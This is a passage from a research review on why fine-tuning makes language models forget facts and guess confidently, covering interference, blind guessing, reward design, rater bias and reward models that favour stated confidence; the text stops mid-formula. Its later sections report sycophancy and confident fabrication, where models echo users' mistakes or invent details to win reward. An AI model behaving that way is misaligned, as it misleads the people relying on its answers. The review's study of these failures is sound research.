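Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also used invented people in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 1.5B further pretraining on biographies of 2,000 people, fine-tuned it on questions about half of them, and tested it on the other half. They then replaced all the training questions of one type with questions about people who weren't in the biographies. Replacing the birth-year questions lowered accuracy on the test people's birth years from 55% to 25%, but lowered accuracy on their death years only from 65% to 62%. Across the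 four question types, the replaced type lost about half its accuracy after one epoch. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, lost about three quarters.

These losses probably overstate the forgetting. Dang and colleagues compared each model with one that had practiced the same type of question on people it knew, so part of the gap may come from missing practice. The 2024 experiment ruled this out by using reduced training sets. The model had also learned the test facts only recently, and may have forgotten them more easily than facts from its original pretraining. On real facts from EntityQuestions, the loss on the affected type was 37%. Missing practice also complicates their finding that a small number of unfamiliar examples does much more harm when the training set has no known examples of the same type.

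Early stopping is thus an unreliable safeguard. It worked for PaLM 2-S because the model learned the format long before it learned the unfamiliar facts, and because Gekhman and colleagues had suitable questions for choosing when to stop. They noted that the best stopping point may differ between tasks when a model trains on many at once.

### Three explanations for the forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues tested three possible causes of these errors against each other. The first is that the guessing habit from behavior cloning spreads to questions the model could have answered. The second is limited capacity, where new facts replace old ones because the model lacks room for both. The third is interference, where learning about one thing disturbs the model's representations of similar things.

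To separate these explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Half the experiments used names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the possible answers and the training procedure were the same. If the cause were a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should do similar harm. If the cause were limited capacity, the harm should grow with the number of facts for both.

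The model learned all the invented facts in every case. Training on a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on held-out facts by up to 39 points, while training on random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at any scale. Changing the answers made little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented or random ones, accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about 4 with random identifiers.

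This is strong evidence against capacity as the main cause, at least at this scale. The evidence against behavior cloning is weaker. A model trained on a million strings beginning with "Loc_" could learn to guess when it sees such a string but answer normally when asked about Milan. It would then have learned to guess without doing worse on the held-out questions. Those questions are also ones the model knows well, whereas Goldberg's argument concerns questions it has no knowledge to answer. The experiment therefore counts against an indiscriminate habit of guessing as the cause of forgetting, but it leaves open whether SFT teaches models to guess about things they don't know.

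### How similar names interfere

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, a simple mathematical device for storing pairs. Each subject x, such as Milan, has a vector kₓ (its key), and each answer y, such as Italy, has a vector u_y. The memory is a single matrix W, the sum of one product for every stored fact:

W = Σₓ u_answer(x) kₓᵀ

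To look up Milan, the model multiplies W by Milan's key and scores each country by how well its vector matches the result. In practice keys overlap, so other entries also contribute to the result, which wouldn't happen if all the keys were at right angles to each other. The model still answers correctly as long as Italy's score is higher than every other country's.

Now the model takes a training step on "Bergadena is in Greece", with learning rate η. The step adds a new product to the same matrix, and this changes the score of country y for Milan by

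η × u_y · (u_Greece − ū) × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

where ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The middle factor determines which countries gain and which lose. The last factor is the overlap between the two names, and it determines how much of the change reaches Milan. "Bergadena" has a large overlap with real city names, so it nudges Milan towards Greece as well. A random identifier with no overlap would leave Milan alone.

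One nudge is rarely enough to change an answer. Thousands of new facts push towards different countries and partly cancel out, but the remainder grows roughly with the square root of

S = number of new facts × their average squared overlap with Milan

The model starts getting Milan's country wrong when this remainder exceeds Italy's lead over the second-ranked answer. This would also explain why accuracy falls more on MaybeKnown facts, since their correct answers presumably have a smaller lead to begin with.

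Kaplan and colleagues tested the idea by making intermediate names, replacing one or two parts of a realistic place name with random pieces. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts about each kind.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Forgetting (points) |
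|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two parts random | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one part random | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The order is as predicted, but the formula for S predicts less well when the number of facts also changes. Using the similarities in the table, S is about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 202,500, for a million random identifiers, and about 10,000 × 0.71², or 5,000, for 10,000 name-like places. The random identifiers should do more damage, but they did less than half as much. Perhaps much of their measured similarity of 0.45 is of a kind that doesn't cause interference. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it is better read as an explanation of why similar names interfere than as a way to calculate how much a model will forget.

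Dang and colleagues found a similar effect for the wording of questions. They trained a model on reasoning questions about unfamiliar people, then tested it on variants. Accuracy fell by 26% on questions with the original wording, by 19% when the wording and meaning were nearly the same, and by 17% when the wording was similar but the meaning was different, as when "odd number" became "even number". It fell by only 7% when the meaning was the same but the wording was different. If training does more damage where names and wording are similar, some of the spread to new kinds of question in the 2024 experiment could have occurred without a general habit of fabrication.

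### Where in the network the damage occurs

A transformer alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, such as from a person's name to the place where the answer begins. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and earlier research suggests they store much of a model's factual knowledge.

Dang and colleagues attribute the forgetting to changes in attention. In their experiments, training on unfamiliar facts reduced the models' attention to the person's name as they answered, and accuracy fell along with it. When they added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before training, the model forgot much less. Zucchet and colleagues, however, found that attention patterns hardly changed while old knowledge collapsed. They reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with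 no attention layers and concluded that new facts corrupt the feed-forward layers.

The two results may be compatible. Zucchet and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, while Dang and colleagues compared their model with one trained on known facts. Training on known facts raises attention to names, so part of the reduction Dang and colleagues report may be the absence of that increase. In the penalty experiment, the penalty restored accuracy on real-world questions even though attention to the key names fell further, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

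Kaplan and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they trained some parts of the smallest Qwen model and froze the rest.

| Parts trained | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Whole model | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Whole model, no unfamiliar facts | none offered | 95.8% |

Changes to the feed-forward layers are enough to produce all of the forgetting. These changes can also alter attention, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so they could have caused the weaker attention that Dang and colleagues saw.

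### Ways to prevent the forgetting

Training only the attention layers is a sufficient remedy for a developer who wants the model to learn a format and doesn't need it to learn new facts. It works because the model hardly learns the unfamiliar facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained other small parts of the network, the model forgot more as it learned a larger share of the new facts, whichever part they trained. Their paper is inconsistent about whether training all the attention layers is safe. The results for the smallest model show that it is, but the discussion of the larger models states that it is not, and that only one component of those layers should be trained.

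Self-distillation is for developers who do want the model to learn the new facts. The model first trains for one epoch on known facts, and a frozen copy from that point becomes the teacher. Training then continues on the full mixture with an extra term in the loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × KL(teacher's predictions, model's predictions)

The extra term penalizes the model for moving away from the teacher's probabilities on the training examples. With λ = 1, the smallest model still learned 93% of the unfamiliar facts, and its accuracy on held-out facts ended at 91%, about 2 points below its peak instead of 15. Penalizing changes to the parameters themselves left accuracy at only 80% to 83%. The associative-memory account may explain the difference, because it holds that interference does harm by shifting probability between plausible answers. Matching the teacher's predictions limits those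 shifts, whereas a limit on the size of parameter changes treats all changes alike. Consistent with this, the method worked almost as well when the penalty covered only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but using 76 random tokens gave no benefit.

KnownPatch, Dang and colleagues' proposed remedy, changes only the order of the data. The model trains on the unfamiliar facts first and on a small number of known facts at the end. When known facts made up 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained on known facts alone, and much more accurate than one trained on the same data in random order. Accuracy improved considerably even when known facts made up only 5% of the data.

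The model's recovery under KnownPatch shows that at least some of the "forgotten" facts were still in the model, which had lost the ability to retrieve them. The people in the test appear nowhere in the fine-tuning data, so the final examples could not have retaught the model their birth years. The model recovered even on types of fact that those examples left out.

These results all come from short factual questions, and ordinary instruction data is much more varied. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, and tested it on 229 facts that it had known well. Accuracy was 82.1% before training, rose to 86.9% after three epochs, and ended at 79.5% after five. The final accuracy was 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below the base model. The model finished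 at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training, both above its accuracy before training.

This is modest evidence that unfamiliar facts cause forgetting in realistic fine-tuning. The test is small, and using the highest point of any run as the baseline makes the fall look larger. There was also no version of Alpaca without the unfamiliar facts, so the decline could have another cause, such as training for too long. Still, a developer who stopped training when the answers looked best would have stopped too late to avoid the decline. A language model acting as judge rated the answers from ordinary SFT highest after four epochs, and by then accuracy on the known facts had already dropped to 80.3%.

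### Small adapters and fewer refusals

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which might do less harm because it freezes the original parameters and trains only a small set of additional ones. In the comparison by Kaplan and colleagues, LoRA helped slightly, with accuracy on held-out facts ending at 81% to 83%, compared with 78% for ordinary SFT.

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between 1 and 3,000 unfamiliar facts. The model learned nearly all of them, but as the number grew, its score fell on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer wrongly. Mixing in facts the model already knew gave the best balance between knowledge gained and lost, although it slowed learning. With ten known facts for each of 3,000 new ones, the model learned only 48% of the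 new facts in ten epochs, compared with 98% when no known facts were added. When the training data overrepresented some answers, the model tended to default to them.

Pletenev and colleagues also started from a chat model that had already learned to decline some questions, so their results offer some evidence about guessing. The other experiments in this section mostly began with models that had no such training, and scored only whether answers were right. After LoRA training, the chat model became more confident and declined to answer in only a few cases. This is what we would expect if the argument from imitation is right, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar facts caused the change. Every training example, including those about known facts, came with an answer, so the model may have declined less often because it saw no examples of declining.

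## Experiments on guessing beyond the model's knowledge

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested whether unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess. To isolate their effect, they kept the training questions the same and changed only the answers to the unfamiliar ones. They used Llama 2 7B and ran experiments with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reward models. In all three cases, the unfamiliar training examples determined how the model later responded to unfamiliar questions.

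### The blind guess

A base model already connects a familiar question with its answer, so fine-tuning on it is easy. An unfamiliar question offers no such connection, and the model memorizes these answers slowly, as Gekhman and colleagues found. It has a quicker way to reduce its loss, which is to learn what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to be and respond to all of them in the same way. Kang and colleagues call the best such response an intelligent "blind guess":

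P_blind = the distribution P that minimizes Σᵢ loss(P, sᵢ)

The sum is over the unfamiliar training examples, and sᵢ is the training signal for the i-th one, which is an answer to imitate in SFT or a reward rule in reinforcement learning. P is the same for every question.

In SFT the loss on an example with answer yᵢ is −log P(yᵢ). If a share q(y) of the unfamiliar examples has the answer y, the average loss of a blind guess on them is −Σ q(y) log P(y), which is lowest when P(y) = q(y). The best blind guess therefore matches the frequencies of the unfamiliar answers. If 40% of them are "United States", it gives that answer a probability of 40%. This is the extreme case of Gao's argument about hidden information, in which the model has no information about what the demonstrator knows. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question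 was unfamiliar.

The first test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. In both training sets, half the questions were familiar to the model and half were unfamiliar. In the first set, the answers were spread evenly across all four letters. In the second, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On those questions, guessing evenly among all four letters gives a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, while guessing evenly between B and C gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

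Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D. Nothing in pretraining would make a model favor B and C on exactly the least familiar questions, so this pattern came from fine-tuning. However, a question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%, so the model had partial knowledge of many of these answers.

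Multiple-choice questions don't let a model abstain, so Kang and colleagues also used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Here they classed a question as unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 answers sampled from the base model were wrong. They made three training sets from the same questions.

| Training answers | As test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| Right answer to every question | more wrong answers |
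| "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, right answers to the rest | more abstentions |
| "I don't know" to the same number of questions, regardless of familiarity | no change in how often the model abstains |

The third set, the control, contains as many abstentions as the second, but the model trained on it abstained as often on questions it could answer as on questions it couldn't. Examples of "I don't know" therefore help only if they are paired with questions the model can't answer. This fits the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, in which writers who abstain at a fixed rate don't make the model's answers any more reliable. It also supports Goldberg's warning that a model trained to abstain on questions it can answer will learn to withhold facts it knows.

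The TriviaQA result doesn't show that SFT created the guessing. By definition, the base model already gave mostly wrong answers to the unfamiliar questions, so training on right answers may simply have left the guessing in place. In the small model that Zucchet and colleagues trained, overconfidence about unseen people appeared during pretraining, at the same time as knowledge of the people in the training data. Kang and colleagues do show that the answers given to unfamiliar questions in training determine whether the model keeps guessing or starts to abstain.

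### Changing the reward

Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes for reinforcement learning. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. The first also deducted 3 points for abstaining, while the second gave 0. By the formula for the guessing threshold, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining at any level of confidence under the first scheme, but only above 60% under the second. A random guess on MMLU earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than abstaining under the first scheme but worse under the second.

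Reinforcement learning started from SFT models that already abstained on about half of the MMLU questions and 40% of the TriviaQA ones. This avoided the problem Goldberg had pointed out, that reinforcement learning can't reward a response the model never produces. As the test questions became less familiar, models trained under the first scheme guessed more often, while those trained under the second abstained more often.

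Naboulsi asked for this kind of experiment, although this one used short questions rather than invented citations. The TriviaQA result also suggests that a guessing habit can spread from questions where guessing helps to questions where it rarely does, since the model guessed at trivia answers even though a blind guess is almost never right.

### When the reward model is guessing

Long answers are harder to reward, because someone has to check every claim in them. Developers often train a reward model to do the checking, but it may not have learned the facts either. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to give 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones. When all the unfamiliar training examples were right answers, the reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers moved towards 1, whether or not those answers were true. The scores moved towards 0 when the unfamiliar training examples were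 all wrong.

Scoring false claims as true is the more damaging mistake for a reward model. Suppose a biography earns 2 points for each true fact, loses 3 for each false one, and neither gains nor loses points for leaving a fact out. To maximize its expected score, the language model should include a fact only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. But if the reward model scores every unfamiliar claim as true, each one earns 2 points, so training encourages the language model to invent details.

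Kang and colleagues therefore proposed conservative reward models, which score a claim low when they can't judge it. The method relies on the reward model and the writer of its training data having the same gaps in their knowledge:

1. A base model, after some fine-tuning or with a few examples in the prompt, writes answers to the task's prompts.
2. A fact-checker labels the claims in those answers as true or false.
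3. The same base model trains on the labeled answers to become the reward model.

When the model writing the answers lacks knowledge of a topic, most of its claims are false. The reward model has the same gaps, so most of the unfamiliar examples in its training data have low scores, and it learns to treat unfamiliar claims as probably false. The ordinary reward model in the comparison was trained on answers from GPT-3.5, a stronger model. Many of GPT-3.5's claims were true but unfamiliar to the reward model, so it learned to score unfamiliar claims highly. Schulman had warned of the same mismatch in knowledge when small models are trained to imitate ChatGPT.

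The tasks were to write biographies and to describe the plots of books and films. The table shows the average share of facts that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two reinforcement learning models stated about the same number of true facts, so the conservative one did better by stating fewer false ones. For example, *Sam and Friends* was a television puppet show. When asked about it, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model with the conservative reward called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

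Some of the gain may have come from a difference in training data. The conservative reward model was trained on text by Llama 2, whose text it later scored, while the ordinary reward model was trained only on text by GPT-3.5. The conservative model may therefore have been better at detecting Llama 2's typical errors. Still, as Kang and colleagues had predicted, the ordinary model greatly overestimated the rewards of unfamiliar answers, and the conservative model didn't.

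### The same abstentions with different answers

Kang and colleagues trained each model for a single task, and their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions. Answers in ordinary instruction data are longer and mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training on the unknown facts. They used the base version of Qwen 3 4B, with crowd-written prompts and answers from the Open Assistant project. They split each answer into separate claims and classed a claim as known if the base model could consistently produce it in response to differently worded questions.

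They then built three training sets from the same prompts. In every set, the answer was an abstention for the same 302 examples. The other 1,777 examples had real answers, whose factual claims were all known in the first set, half known in the second and all unknown in the third. All three sets kept claims that needed no factual knowledge. Each model then wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automatic fact-checker compared the claims with Wikipedia.

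| Known share of factual claims | Claims per training answer | Abstentions (of 500) | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The 302 abstentions had a large effect only when the other answers stayed within what the model knew. When the other answers contained no claims the model knew, it abstained on 4 biographies, the same number as a model trained on the original Open Assistant answers without the added abstentions. This is more direct evidence for the argument from imitation than the TriviaQA experiment, because the three models trained with added abstentions all had the same ones.

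Blind guessing may explain this. When the training answers contain only claims the model knows, the abstentions are its main examples of what to do when it lacks knowledge. When the answers also include claims it doesn't know, the model sees many more examples in which it lacks the knowledge and is trained to answer anyway. The control set in the TriviaQA experiment had much the same defect, because abstaining there was unrelated to what the model knew.

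The formula doesn't match the numbers closely. In the third set, where roughly every training example counts as unfamiliar, the blind guess is to abstain about 15% of the time (302 of 2,079 examples), but the model abstained on less than 1% of the biographies. This may be because a model that always gives its most probable response would almost never abstain if abstaining had only a 15% probability. The number of abstentions in training also matters. When Becker and colleagues reduced it from 302 to 100 in a similar set with mostly known claims, the model abstained on 66 biographies instead of 252.

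The higher share of supported claims is harder to interpret than the abstentions. The first model wrote about only 57% of the people, probably the better-known ones, which alone would raise the share. Per biography written, the first model made about 9 supported and 9 unsupported claims, and the second made about 9 and 13. The first model also stated far fewer true facts in total. On a second test, with 500 subjects from real conversations with chatbots, the models had more knowledge of the subjects and the differences were smaller. Across the models, abstentions fell from 97 to 45 and then 22, and the supported share went from 84.7% to 78.7% and 79.0%.

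Becker and colleagues didn't hold the number of claims per answer constant. Lowering the known share also left fewer claims in each answer, because the model knew most of the claims in the original data. The second model still wrote more claims per biography than the first, although shorter training answers might teach a model to write less. Shorter answers also don't obviously explain why abstentions disappeared. A more serious possibility is that the model learned something other than to guess, because removing everything it knew from an answer also removed the most basic facts.

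The result also comes from one base model and one data set, and the experiment didn't test the most realistic case. About 79% of the factual claims in the original answers were within this model's knowledge, a share between those in the first and second rows of the table. Abstentions fell from 214 to 13 between those rows, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm is done by the fifth or so of claims in ordinary data that fall outside the model's knowledge.

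### Generic answers to half-remembered questions

Guessing could spread from questions the model can't answer to questions whose answers it has stored but recalls poorly. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, argue that this happens when the facts used in fine-tuning are obscure, even if the model saw all of them in pretraining.

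In one simulation, a small transformer learned invented facts during pretraining, some of which appeared much more often than others. Fine-tuning on the most frequent facts gave about 10% better accuracy on new questions than fine-tuning on the rarest ones. Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, because the model could recall all the facts in the format used for pretraining. Longer pretraining narrowed the gap.

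Their explanation is a shortcut. Asked for the occupation of Edwin Wallock, a little-known actor, a model can recall something about Wallock or answer "actor" because that is a common occupation. Ghosal and colleagues worked out when training favors the shortcut in a one-layer transformer that reads two tokens, one for the subject and one for the type of question. Its answer is a mixture of what the two tokens suggest, and attention sets the weights. A training step changes the attention on the subject in proportion to

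relevance of the subject − relevance of the question type

where a token's relevance measures how far its contribution moves the prediction towards the right answer. If the model has stored the fact well, the subject is more relevant and gains attention. If it has stored the fact poorly, "occupation" alone may be the better clue to "actor", and attention moves away from the name. Every question about an occupation contains the same question-type token, so this change also affects people whose occupation the model does know. Well-stored facts survive a larger loss of attention, so the poorly stored ones fail first.

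They tested this on Llama 7B with questions about countries, sports and occupations. The training answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". None of the test questions had these answers, so a model that gave them by default would always be wrong. One training set covered well-known subjects and the other obscure ones. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. Attention to the subject's name was also lower in the model trained on obscure subjects. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but the model trained on obscure subjects did worse on less popular ones.

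Both models beat the 20.1% that the base model scored from a prompt alone, so training on obscure facts still helped, though less. Unlike the simulation, the experiment on Llama also can't separate facts the model stored poorly from facts it never stored. On history questions from MMLU, training on the half of the data the model knew best gave 61.4%, compared with 58.8% for all the data and 55.6% for the other half.

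This advice can probably be reconciled with the finding that training only on HighlyKnown facts makes a model worse at recalling weakly known ones, because the two training sets differ. The more popular half of a data set probably includes many facts the model recalls only sometimes, and Gekhman and colleagues got their best results from training on those.

### Whether interference rules out learned guessing

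Kaplan et al. concluded that the errors that follow SFT come from interference between similar names, not from a learned habit of answering. Kang et al. and Becker et al. found that training does teach such a habit. These conclusions are compatible because Kaplan et al. measured forgetting, while the other two groups measured what the model does when it lacks the answer.

Training on random identifiers did almost no damage. This is evidence against an indiscriminate habit of guessing, but it is consistent with the blind guess, which applies only to unfamiliar questions. Kang's models still answered most familiar questions correctly. The model's internal representations of real cities fit this reading, since training on random identifiers changed them no more than learning the question format did.

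The test is even less sensitive to guessing because Kaplan and colleagues assigned the invented places to countries in roughly equal numbers, so the blind guess gives every country about the same probability. If that guess partly influenced the model's answer about Milan, it would add about the same probability to every country, and Italy would still come first. Accuracy would fall only if the guess almost completely replaced the model's memory. The experiment also couldn't detect whether the model had become less willing to abstain, because abstaining was never an option.

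Ghosal and colleagues also try to explain errors on facts the model has stored. Like Dang and colleagues, they blame attention, whereas Kaplan and colleagues and Zucchet and colleagues blame damage to the stored facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model could still learn the shortcut, yet it forgot little. This is good evidence that the shortcut does little harm to well-known facts when half the training data are also well known. Ghosal and colleagues would predict the same result, because they argue that training on well-known facts counteracts the shortcut and that well-stored facts are less susceptible to it. They found their effect on less popular facts after training on obscure ones. Both mechanisms could operate, and Kaplan and colleagues say that their three explanations don't exclude one another.

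Guessing can be reversed quickly, which also suggests that it differs from forgetting. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on ordinary questions until it largely stopped abstaining on unanswerable ones. About 60 training steps on examples of abstaining then restored much of its earlier abstention.

A direct test would start with a model that abstains on places it doesn't know, train it on random identifiers, and count how many abstentions remain. If interference were the full explanation, nearly all of them should remain. None of these studies ran this test, though the known-share experiment comes closest.

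The distinction affects which remedy a developer should choose. Self-distillation reduces forgetting, but its teacher was trained only on questions with answers, so it gives the student no examples of abstaining. There is therefore no reason to expect self-distillation to reduce guessing.

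## What people and reward models prefer: confident answers against correct ones

Preference optimization usually follows SFT, so it could weaken or strengthen a habit of guessing. If the people who compare answers prefer confident ones, the reward model could learn that preference, and the language model could then learn it from the reward model. Researchers have looked for this preference in the people, the reward model and the language model.

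### What raters punish and what they miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to check 900 texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, much more than factual errors did.

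This ranking encourages guessing, because if a refusal scores below an error, the formula for the guessing threshold implies that guessing scores better than refusing at any level of confidence. But the result may not apply to "I don't know". A model that refuses to summarize an article it was given has plainly failed, whereas abstaining when asked for an obscure birthday is reasonable, and these raters never judged a case like that.

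Hosking and colleagues also tested whether tone affects how many errors people find. They used hidden instructions to make five models write in different styles, such as "cautious, defensive and uncertain" or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors. The researchers also checked a sample of about 60 texts in each style themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

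| Style | Texts with factual errors, by crowdworkers' count | By the researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style that had the most. The samples are small, so the difference between 20% and 25% could be chance, but the crowdworkers missed too many errors for chance to explain. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the faulty texts in the assertive style, compared with 57% in the cautious style. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, the earlier calculation gives a guessing threshold of zero for the assertive style and 12% for the cautious style.

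The cautious texts probably had a lower error rate because they were shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Caution did not make the models better informed. Raters also scored texts higher for quality when other people had judged them more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that raters rewarded assertiveness itself.

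### A plain statement already sounds certain

A model can sound certain without writing "I'm certain". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people trivia questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI system's reply. The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of replies that began with an expression of certainty, and on about as many that began with a plain "The answer is". When the reply began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. Training can therefore make a model sound more certain just by removing its hedges.

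Zhou and colleagues also tested nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions. The models rarely indicated how sure they were unless the prompt asked them to. When they expressed certainty, they were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% when they expressed doubt. Their wording gave some indication of accuracy, but far too little to justify the participants' trust in it.

To find the source of the overconfidence, Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training and examined the preference data. They concluded that RLHF was a key contributor and that annotators are biased against expressions of uncertainty.

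A rater who prefers "It is Punta Gorda" to "It may be Punta Gorda" has made a sensible choice, because the first answer is more direct and more useful. Removing hedges adds wrong answers only if the model also guesses where it would have abstained, or changes its claims to match what raters prefer.

### Agreement with the user

Models change what they assert to fit a user's views, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five assistants became less accurate when users suggested a wrong answer while saying they weren't sure. Accuracy fell by up to 27% for Llama 2. Assistants also repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem, even though they named the right poet when asked directly. In such cases the model still has the fact, although the error resembles forgetting.

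To see whether raters encourage this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of crowdworker preferences, on 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. An effect of that size can still matter, since a 5-point advantage more than tripled the share of confident answers in the earlier RLHF example.

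Agreeing with the user is often correct, however, so a rater who prefers agreement may simply be preferring the truth. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by classifying the user's claim as well as the answer. Their grader, a language model, matched human labels about 92% of the time. They measured how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

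| Data set | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three data sets, the most common result was a tie. When people did prefer agreement, it was often agreement with true claims, which is good evidence against a general taste for flattery. The exception is Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers to their own prompts. There, agreement was especially popular when the user's moral claim was invalid. In Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values, annotators slightly preferred answers that pushed back. Whom a developer recruits and what it asks them therefore affect which answers are preferred in the data.

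The data record which answer won but not why, so even when the winning answer was right to agree with the user, a model trained on it might learn that agreement earns reward whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it by training models on these data sets.

### The same answer with a different confidence score

Reward models, like human raters, sometimes prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, comparing corrections with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake. The test was demanding because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer,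 but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

An answer that agrees with the user differs from a correction in content, length and tone, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, varied only the stated confidence. They took prompts from RewardBench, a test set that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and added an instruction to end with a confidence score from 0 to 10. They attached a random high score (7 to 10) or a random low one (0 to 3) to the existing answers and compared the rewards.

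The reward models consistently favored an answer with a high confidence score over the same answer with a low one, even when it was the worse answer of its pair. When Leng and colleagues attached low scores to the better answers and high scores to the worse ones, the models chose the worse answers much more often than they had without scores. All the reward models tested had this bias, though its strength varied. So did models trained with DPO, which can serve as reward models because a reward for each answer can be computed from their probabilities. The bias was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence score.

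It is less clear that raters caused this bias. Leng and colleagues point out that preference data generally contain no confidence scores, so raters had little chance to reward a score of 9 over a 2. The reward models may have generalized from confident wording. They may also have learned from pretraining that high scores tend to accompany good things.

Leng and colleagues then compared two pairs of publicly available models before and after preference optimization. One pair was based on Llama 3 8B and trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The other was Tulu 2 7B, trained with DPO. The models' stated confidence was spread over the scale before preference optimization and concentrated near the top afterwards, on all six test sets. We would expect this shift if the reward favored high confidence, but it doesn't show that calibration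 got worse, because accuracy can change too.

### Two corrections to the reward

Both of Leng and colleagues' corrections aim to reward high confidence only when the answer is good. PPO-M changes the reward model. It attaches high and low confidence scores to both answers in each preference pair, then fine-tunes an existing reward model R with the loss

−log σ(R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

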